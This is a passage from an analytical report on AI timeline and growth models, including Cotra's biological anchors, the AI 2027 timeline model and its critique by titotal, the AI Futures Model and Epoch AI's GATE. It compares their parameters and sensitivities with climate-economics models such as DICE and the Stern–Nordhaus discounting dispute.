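By 2026, forecasters could check three of the four inputs against several years of data. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concluded that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithms. The table compares her assumptions with trends that Epoch AI measured, as reported in John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

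| Growth per year | Cotra's 2020 assumption | Measured trend |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Spending on the largest training run, to 2025 | 2.2- to 2.7-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | about 3-fold |

Cotra assumed that training spending would grow from the $20 million she thought likely for 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost $400 million. That is less than half of Cotra's forecast, but more than ten times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. She also expected spending to grow much more slowly after 2025, so her spending forecast could still turn out badly wrong.

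The error about algorithms compounds quickly. Over five years, growth of 1.32-fold a year makes the same hardware four times as useful, while threefold growth makes it 243 times as useful. Changing only this rate in the example moves the date from 2044 to 2032. Changing only the requirement would have the same effect if it were divided by about 20,000.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test but not yet on a goal that nobody has reached. If she had used 16 months unchanged, the example would give 2038. About half of the 12-year error therefore comes from her adjustment, and the rest from the image data, which understated progress in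 the most advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was closer to the measured trend than hers, and was the only input on which they were more optimistic than Cotra.

There were early warnings about the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this admission, mostly as an aside in an argument about computer hardware. In 2022 a reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year instead of every 2.5 years.

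Astral Codex Ten attributes the late forecast almost entirely to this input. As evidence, it notes that the predicted date moved to about 2030 when Crox updated Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. But besides entering the faster growth in computation and algorithms, Crox lowered the requirement for automating the whole economy from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
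|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The lower requirement accounts for roughly six to eight of the 12 years, depending on which change is applied first. It is much less certain than the growth rates. Crox derived it from his estimate that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he admitted was hard to support with data.

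People argued most about the anchors, while the largest measured error was in algorithmic progress. The anchors could also be wrong, but nobody can check the requirement they estimate until someone trains a transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors mattered little, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. If Crox is right about the requirement, though, Cotra's critics were also arguing about an important input.

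The model's design may have encouraged the focus on anchors. Cotra gave the compute requirement a probability distribution but used single values for growth in spending, prices and algorithms, which Hobbhahn thought made the model overconfident. A variance-based sensitivity analysis would have attributed all the uncertainty about the date to the compute requirement and none to algorithmic progress.

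## The AI 2027 timeline model and its successor

Cotra had to guess how much computation a transformative AI would need, but by 2025 forecasters could measure a trend instead. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then tested how often AI systems completed the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since 2024, although the faster rate was based on only a few systems.

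In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built the accompanying timeline model, described in *Timelines Forecast*, to forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

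The simpler of their two methods starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and extends the trend until the horizon reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that length at 10 years and Jurkovic at 1.5 months, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also assumes that AI tools increasingly speed up AI research, which shortens the forecast period. Lifland's median date was August 2027.

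### Two curves for the time horizon

Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. On the exponential curve every doubling takes the same time, T:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

where H0 is the horizon at the start. Lifland and Jurkovic set T at 4.5 months. On the faster curve, each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before. They set α at 10%, so the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

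T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

and the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α at 10%, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket falls to zero at t = T/α, which is 45 months here, so the horizon becomes infinite then. Any number of doublings a forecaster requires therefore takes less than 45 months.

| Required horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Doublings | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
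|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

These figures leave out the remaining gaps and the effect of AI on research. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's, which delays the date by 28 months on the exponential curve but only 8 months on the faster one. As with ρ and γ in the PAGE runs, how much one input matters depends on another. An analyst who tested the required horizon only on the faster curve would conclude that it hardly matters.

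### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) derived the equation for the faster curve, which the original write-up had described only in words. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite, T/α, does not depend on the starting horizon or the required one. A forecaster could start with a horizon of one nanosecond, require one of a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

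A Reddit user had tried something similar in the published code by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date stayed in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The same change in the example above adds 36 doublings, which delay Lifland's date by more than 13 years on the exponential curve and by 8 months on the faster one.

Lifland and Jurkovic had also fixed α at 10% in every run with faster growth. titotal found little evidence for that number or for the curve itself. To show how weakly METR's 11 data points constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two different curves to them. Both curves grow faster than exponentially and fit about equally well, but one predicts an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

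Climate economists had the same difficulty with the damage exponent, because losses from mild warming are little help in estimating losses from severe warming. Both forecasts depend on the part of the curve that nobody has observed, so a modeller can choose a convenient equation without contradicting any data.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI assistance, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3% to 30%. Backward runs don't prove that a forecast is wrong, but this one revealed a conflict between the model and its makers' stated beliefs.

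### The reply and the corrections

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but rejects the test. It argues that how easy the next doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. In the 15-nanosecond example, the first doubling would take about 16 years instead of 4.5 months, and the predicted date would be about 160 years later instead of 8 months later.

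This is a good answer to the nanosecond test. Nordhaus had similarly argued that anyone who changes either ρ or η should refit the other to match observed returns. But the reply doesn't justify choosing a curve of this shape.

The AI Futures Project's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is one METR had also made. If an AI can eventually do every task that people can, however long, at least 80% of the time, its 80% horizon is infinite. The trend must then rise faster than exponentially at some point. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a superhuman system needs only a horizon longer than one person could achieve in a lifetime, which an exponential trend can reach. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project concedes that the horizon could follow an exponential path for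 years first.

Lifland's intuitions did not match a constant α either. He estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without checking what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%.

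The criticism led to corrections. The code had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. At the halfway point, it used a speedup of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing this alone makes his median nine months later. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

After suggestions from Johnson, Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, moving the median from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each revision. The largest, 13 months, came from new equations in which each software improvement takes more research effort than the last. Making the faster curve more likely at long horizons than at short ones added five months, and allowing for uncertainty about α added one month. All the fixes together moved the median to November 2029 and lowered the chance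 of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues replaced the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new model, which simulates research at a leading AI company. Staff, AI coders and experiments produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and more computing power raise "effective compute", the amount of training computation adjusted for how efficiently the company uses it. The time horizon rises with effective compute, and better AI coders speed up the next round of research.

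The first milestone is now an "automated coder", an AI system capable enough that a company with one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, the model tracks AI's "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can replace human researchers too.

Visitors to the project's website can enter their own values for the inputs, including the current doubling time, the required horizon and how much easier or harder each doubling gets. They can also choose exponential growth, so a user who shares titotal's doubts about the curve only has to change a setting. By contrast, Sterner and Persson had to rewrite DICE before economists could vary how easily other goods replace nature.

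The new model put the superhuman coder much later than the old one. With Lifland's median inputs and the faster curve, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before the milestone, partly because of diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Limits on the computing power available for experiments | 1 year |
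| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Other updated inputs, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

About three of the five years of delay come from changes to how the model represents research. The AI Futures Project says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. The shape of the growth curve had drawn most of the criticism, but it accounts for little of the delay because both versions compared here use faster-than-exponential growth.

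### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of an automated coder as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. Both use the same equations, so their forecasts should be easier to compare than Stern's and Nordhaus's estimates. A reader asked in the comments which disagreements account for the gap and how large they are.

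One published difference is the current doubling time, which Kokotajlo put at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. For a simplified calculation, suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and must reach one year (2,000 hours) for an automated coder, and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, the median value in the December model. The horizon then reaches a year after 30 months with Kokotajlo's doubling time and 34 with Lifland's. The full model also includes feedback from AI to research, but the doubling time probably accounts for only a few months of the two-year gap.

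Some of the gap may come from adjustments the two forecasters made outside the model. In December Kokotajlo's inputs gave a median of 2029 and Lifland's gave late 2030. Kokotajlo added a year to be cautious. Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. If they made similar adjustments in April, the difference between them would account for about half a year of the gap. The rest must come from other inputs, such as the required horizon or the effect of AI on research, but the April update does not show how much each contributes. The two also disagree about how quickly AI's research taste improves, but that mainly affects what happens after the automated coder arrives.

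Both medians had moved at least a year earlier since December, partly because of new measurements. METR had updated its test suite, and newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend of 2024 and 2025. In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months. After seeing the same results, they chose different lower values, so even this input is partly a matter of judgement.

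Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a change of judgement, since nobody had measured what horizon an automated coder needs. It brings the date forward by about two and a half months in the simplified calculation, and would bring it forward by six months on an exponential curve with the same doubling time. The December and April settings alone don't show that one of the two new numbers came largely from test results and the other from an impression of a single system.

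The choice of curve can matter more than the whole difference between the two forecasters. In December Kokotajlo tried exponential growth with his other inputs unchanged, and his date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the date became 2030. He doubted that he should keep the required horizon fixed in this test, because changing the curve also changes how he interprets a given horizon length.

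### Extrapolating beyond METR's tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. By May even the expanded suite was inadequate for some systems, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kokotajlo's required horizon of one year is 125 times that limit. Longer tasks are also more expensive to build and to time people on, and Kokotajlo feared that METR would have practically stopped measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters then could not tell which curve the trend was following.

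The measured horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. The two horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. At a constant doubling time of four months, that gap equals about two years of progress, unless the required horizon also depends on the task.

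In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and different views on the curve could lead to vastly different dates. It added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work.

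A simple version of the uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The resulting date is around May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

Estimates of the current uplift vary more. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey, employees' estimates averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, an uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months. Still, this disagreement is more useful than the one about required horizons, because researchers can run better trials of how much AI currently helps programmers.

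All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. The AI Futures Project admits that these people may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs. Readers of the project's blog particularly distrusted the revenue method. One pointed out that competition could hold down revenue however capable the systems become.

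The August forecasts moved slightly earlier, but the question being forecast also became more precise. The forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. A forecaster who expects such intervention could agree with every input and still expect a later date. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

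### Forecasters with later dates

The original 2025 project has the clearest example of people with later timelines entering their own values. Lifland and Jurkovic asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch to supply inputs for their second method. This method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, and adds a separate delay for each ability AI would still need to become a superhuman coder. Lifland's inputs gave a median of 2028, and FutureSearch's gave 2032.

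Both assumed the same range of dates for the starting point. The table compares their median estimates of the remaining gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without feedback from tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
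| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch expected a smaller delay from the time horizon than Lifland did. Its date was later than his mainly because of the other gaps, especially working without feedback and problems nobody had identified. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data on time horizons and on cost and speed than on the other gaps. A model based only on the horizon trend would have left out most of this disagreement, or even given FutureSearch the earlier date.

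Other readers changed the disputed curve. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an experiment that set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth in the 2025 code to about zero, because that assumption looked suspicious. One commenter who chose exponential growth in the December model got a date of 2042 for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's date after the same change was eight years earlier, so the other inputs must also matter a great deal. A METR researcher instead published a simplified version of the whole model.

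titotal rejected more than the numbers. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, titotal declines to offer an alternative model, arguing that turning such shaky beliefs into precise yearly forecasts would only encourage overconfidence. The AI Futures Project answered that people deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, already rely on some view of AI timelines, even if they never put a number on it. That is a reasonable defence of making forecasts, but it gives an analyst no values of titotal's to substitute into the model.

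## Economists' growth models of AI: Nordhaus's tests and GATE

Cotra and the AI Futures Project tried to forecast when AI will reach a given level of capability. Economists have more often asked how much AI could speed up economic growth. Nordhaus worked on this question. In 2025, the research organization Epoch AI published a growth model that it calls an integrated assessment model of AI automation.

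### Nordhaus's condition for explosive growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015; journal version 2021) examined the idea that progress in computing will eventually make economic growth accelerate sharply. He called this the Singularity and defined it as growth of more than 20% a year.

The cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53% a year since 1940 without any such acceleration. Nordhaus's explanation was that "the economy does not run on bits alone", since people also need food, energy and labour. The effect of cheap computation therefore depends on how easily computation can replace them. He measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Sterner and Persson had added the same kind of elasticity to DICE for environmental goods.

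If σ is above 1, spending on information rises as its price falls, so it takes up a growing share of the economy and pulls the overall growth rate up. If σ is below 1, its share shrinks, and the slowest sectors end up setting the pace. For two groups of consumer goods whose productivity grows at rates h1 and h2, the ratio of their shares changes each year by

(σ − 1) × (h1 − h2)

With σ at 1.25 and a productivity gap of 10% a year, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Computers made up 2.0% of consumption in 2000, so at that rate they would reach 2.6% in 2010, which is almost exactly their actual share that year.

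The effect is stronger in production, because computers help make more computers. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, and σ at 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. By year 80, wages were rising by 200% a year, although workers received almost none of the economy's total income. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. With σ below 1, the same rate of innovation leaves output per person stagnant in the long run.

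### Seven tests on US data

Nordhaus then listed changes that should show up in economic statistics if a Singularity were approaching, and looked for them in US data.

| Expected change | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods with falling prices | a slight shift away from them, 1929–2012 | negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | average of 1.3% a year since 1949, declining slightly | negative |
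| Capital's share of income rises | up by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital gets cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate | 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | capital grew more slowly than output | negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | positive |
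| Wage growth accelerates | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% a year once capital received about 80% of income. He extended the two positive trends and estimated that capital's share would reach that level around 2100 and that information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the Singularity was not near.

The evidence from capital's share is weak in both directions. Nordhaus's model counts only information capital as capital, but his test includes all income that doesn't go to workers, such as income from housing. He also extended past trends at a constant rate, although in his model the shift towards capital speeds up as growth does.

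Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that official statistics miss much of the benefit of digital products. Nordhaus estimated that counting the time people spend on free internet services would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Two of his tests also compare shares at current prices, so errors in measuring prices hardly affect them.

Nordhaus's conclusion applies to the US economy up to about 2014, before large language models. He called it tentative and suggested that people worried about a Singularity should rerun the tests as new data came in.

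A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, asks whether the tests are a good check on AI timelines. They are a poor check on when AI will reach a given capability, because productivity and wages respond only after companies start using new systems. A forecaster could accept all seven results and still expect an automated coder in 2028. The tests are better suited to checking claims that AI is already transforming the economy.

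### From investment to automation in GATE

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch AI's model of the same name, which stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. Investment buys computation, which lets AI take over more tasks. This automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more investment. As in DICE, an imaginary planner chooses the path with the highest discounted welfare. In DICE, the economy's emissions cause warming that reduces output. The feedback from automation in GATE raises output instead, and the model has no equation for harm caused by AI.

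Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. Research makes hardware more efficient at the rate

θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where H is the efficiency already reached and I is spending on research. A higher φ means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a higher λ means that extra spending helps more, and θ makes the result fit today's growth. Software follows an equation of the same form. By default, progress slows to zero as hardware approaches 100,000 times its 2025 efficiency and software 10,000 times.

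The planner divides effective compute, which is the stock of computation multiplied by software efficiency, between training AI systems and running them. Another equation converts effective training compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. This equation is the counterpart of the damage function in DICE and has similarly little evidence behind it. The share stays at about 10% until effective compute reaches roughly 10^30.5 FLOP. After that, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5 FLOP. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Running a system for longer can partly replace training, so using 100,000 times more computation to run a system is worth about 300 times more training.

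Epoch AI based the 10^36.5 figure on Cotra's biological anchors, so GATE uses the input that her critics disputed most. Users can vary the figure from 10^33 to 10^41, but Crox's later estimate of 2 × 10^32 is below that range. Cotra also assumed the algorithms of 2020, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025, and Epoch AI documents no conversion between the two. Five years of software progress at GATE's initial rate would reduce the compute requirement about 14-fold.

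That initial rate is 70% a year, or a doubling about every 16 months. Epoch AI chose this rate because it expected progress towards automating all tasks to be slower than progress on narrow tests. Cotra gave the same reason for the estimate that turned out least accurate. Epoch AI has elsewhere measured threefold growth a year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months and slightly faster than the top of GATE's range.

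### Why GATE can grow explosively when σ is below 1

GATE's default production function, leaving out a constant, is

Y = T^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital and T is effective labour, a combination of every task in the economy. AI and human workers are perfect substitutes within any task that AI can do. The tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest.

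The table shows how far effective labour could rise if AI labour became unlimited in every automated task. It assumes a fixed number of human workers and no automation at the start.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 80% | 12-fold | 59-fold |
| 90% | 35-fold | 350-fold |
| 99% | 1,200-fold | 120,000-fold |

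If the share of automated tasks stopped rising, more computation would eventually add almost nothing to output, much as Nordhaus found for σ below 1. In GATE, though, more computation also raises that share, which loosens the limit on output until it disappears at 100% automation.

Someone could therefore accept Nordhaus's evidence that σ has been below 1 and still expect explosive growth. They would disagree with him about whether cheaper computation also widens the range of work that AI can do, a possibility his model doesn't represent. He did recognize the issue, writing that a Singularity would require AI to do everything people do, including reading bedtime stories and changing flat tires.

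### Where ρ and η enter

The planner in GATE maximizes the same kind of welfare sum as in DICE, so the model also includes η and the pure rate of time preference, which this report calls ρ. (Erdil and colleagues write that rate as β and use ρ for how easily tasks replace one another.) The pure rate of time preference is 5% by default, with a range of 3% to 7%, and η is 1.45, with a range of 1 to 6.

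These values of ρ are high. Stern's 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5% are both below the range. Epoch AI calls the parameter a "consumption discount rate" and took the figures from studies of the rates used to evaluate public projects. Those rates normally apply to goods, but GATE's equation applies ρ to welfare. If the intended rate on goods is 5% and growth is 2%, the Ramsey rule gives a ρ of only 2.1%.

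The choice of η matters even more when growth is fast. The last column shows how much extra consumption in 20 years would justify giving up $1 now if AI raises consumption per person tenfold by then.

| Values | ρ | η | Return required after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's defaults | 5% | 1.45 | $77 |
| GATE with its lowest ρ | 3% | 1.45 | $51 |
| GATE with its lowest η | 5% | 1 | $27 |
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | $10 |
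| Nordhaus's | 1.5% | 2 | $135 |
| Stern's ρ with η at 3 | 0.1% | 3 | $1,020 |

The last two pairs produced almost the same carbon price in DICE, where growth is slow. Here the required returns differ more than sevenfold.

A lower ρ or η should therefore make the planner invest more in AI and bring automation forward, but two features of GATE limit the effect. First, faster automation speeds up growth, which raises the discount rate and makes further investment less attractive. Second, expanding the stock of computing hardware quickly is very expensive. With the default settings, adding as much hardware in one year as already exists costs about ten times as much per unit as expanding very slowly.

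Erdil and colleagues list the discount rate and η among the settings that change how much the planner invests in AI, but their list doesn't give the direction or size of the effect. A user can measure it by changing one setting at a time in Epoch AI's public interface and comparing the saved runs.

In Epoch AI's experience, the inputs that matter most are the computation needed for full automation, the range of computation over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research. Epoch AI does not list discounting among them. It said it planned a sensitivity analysis to clarify the ranking. That ranking will depend on the ranges tested, as it did with PAGE, because users can vary the training requirement by a factor of 100 million but ρ only from 3% to 7%.

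### What GATE takes as given

Users can change dozens of numbers in GATE, but several disputed assumptions are fixed. The elasticity of substitution between tasks must stay below 1, so users can't test the case that Nordhaus thought would produce a Singularity. Automation depends only on effective compute. The tasks never change, and AI takes them over in a fixed order, with no distinction between office work and physical work. By default AI eventually does every task, although users can set a lower maximum.

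Erdil and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say in which direction some of them bias the results. The growth forecasts are probably too low because the model omits AI's effect on research outside computing, and the forecast dates for automation may be too early because it omits shortages of training data. Treating all algorithmic progress as extra computation could make those dates too early or too late, since some new methods reduce the computation needed for existing abilities and others create new abilities.

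The planner is another simplification, because real AI companies compete and capture only part of the benefit of their research. GATE has optional settings in which the planner undervalues research, is unsure how much work AI can automate, or cannot move displaced workers to other jobs. Even so, investment at the start of a run can differ a good deal from what companies actually spend, because the planner invests optimally.

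Solving the model also introduces errors. The program sets five independent values for each of the next 160 years and adjusts all 800 step by step until welfare stops improving. The appendix to *GATE* still contains a drafting note about explaining how this search avoids stopping at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Epoch AI warns that results are unreliable for some settings and advises users to change the inputs slightly and see whether the results jump. Anyone doing a substitution run would need to do this check, or they might mistake a numerical error for the source of a disagreement.

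Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the inputs, not as its own forecasts. It considers GATE more useful for broad patterns than for exact figures, and expects the model to predict poorly near and after full automation. For instance, the model's planner stops training new systems once AI can do every task, because the only benefit of training in GATE is to automate more tasks.

### Reactions and uses

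In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE as a rich framework for linking AI and investment across the economy. The podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics* describes the growth component as fairly standard, with one representative agent making all the big saving and investment decisions.

Epoch AI has used GATE to examine the common objection that economic frictions would prevent explosive growth. Its *AI and explosive growth redux* compares GATE's default run with one that adds undervalued research, uncertain investors and workers who cannot easily change jobs. Epoch AI concluded that explosive growth might occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected, and that the world might be investing far too little in AI.

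The comparison resembles a substitution run, but Epoch AI chose the three frictions itself and added them all at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one matters. Epoch AI conceded that no single model can include every bottleneck. It also warned that the more bottlenecks modellers add to make the results less extreme, the more they risk forcing the model to produce the answer they want. The same risk applies to the default version, because its designers chose which bottlenecks to leave out.

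## How an AI timeline parameter differs from a discount rate

Epoch AI took the term "integrated assessment model" from climate economics, and other writers have used climate modelling as a standard for judging AI forecasts. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight argues that a formal model is most useful when a process follows well-understood rules but behaves in ways too complex for intuition. Global temperature fits that description, but dynomight thinks the AI 2027 horizon forecast doesn't because it mostly extends one line on a graph.

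dynomight instead drew 50 plausible curves by hand through the same METR data. The median date for an 80% horizon of one month was 2032, for one year 2035, and for ten years 2038. The last figure leaves out the many curves that never got that far, since only 54% reached ten years by 2050. The contrast with climate is fair to the physics but flatters an IAM, whose damage function is also a curve that somebody extended well beyond the data.

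*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) calls for independent researchers to test AI timeline models as rigorously as climate models are tested, by challenging the main assumptions, publishing sensitivity analyses and comparing predictions with outcomes.

These writers compare AI forecasting with climate modelling in general. No published work appears to compare it with the Stern–Nordhaus dispute, so the five differences below come from a new comparison.

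### Facts, values and definitions

Stern defended his low ρ on ethical grounds, so no measurement could refute it. Most inputs to a timeline model are factual, such as how fast time horizons double or how much computation training will take. This makes different estimates easier to combine, because two forecasters who disagree about the doubling time can both treat it as unknown and pool their estimates. Averaging economists' discount rates may not make sense when they disagree about values.

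Pooling forecasts works only if they are all about the same event. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second event also requires companies to deploy the machines, but that seems a weak explanation for a 69-year gap. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording of the question, which can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

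In its regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel decides by majority opinion when this has happened, so its members are partly forecasting each other's judgement.

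A forecaster's choice of milestone depends on what the forecast is for. In an online exchange about *Broad Timelines*, a reader complained that milestones such as people becoming "permanently unemployable" were too vague to settle anything. The author agreed but knew of no precise definition that would work for estimating how long people have left to influence AI. Someone worried about jobs and someone worried about cyberattacks could reasonably choose different milestones, partly because they value different things.

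Still, a difference in definitions is easier to deal with than an ethical disagreement, because two forecasters can adopt the same definition for the sake of argument or run a model once with each. But definitions don't explain all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions under a shared definition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

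### Dates and decisions

DICE produces a recommended carbon price, whereas most timeline models produce only a predicted date. People who disagree about the date may still agree on what to do. In an invented example, a safety programme costs $1 billion and prevents $100 billion of harm if powerful AI arrives within ten years. A forecaster who thinks the chance of that is 50% expects a benefit of $50 billion, and one who thinks it is 5% expects $5 billion, so both should pay for the programme. Two people who agree on 50% may still disagree about the programme if one of them thinks it would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

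People who agree about AI capabilities can also disagree about the economic effects. In 2026 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public what would happen under the same three scenarios of AI progress. Even in the rapid scenario, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*. Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes growth ten times faster.

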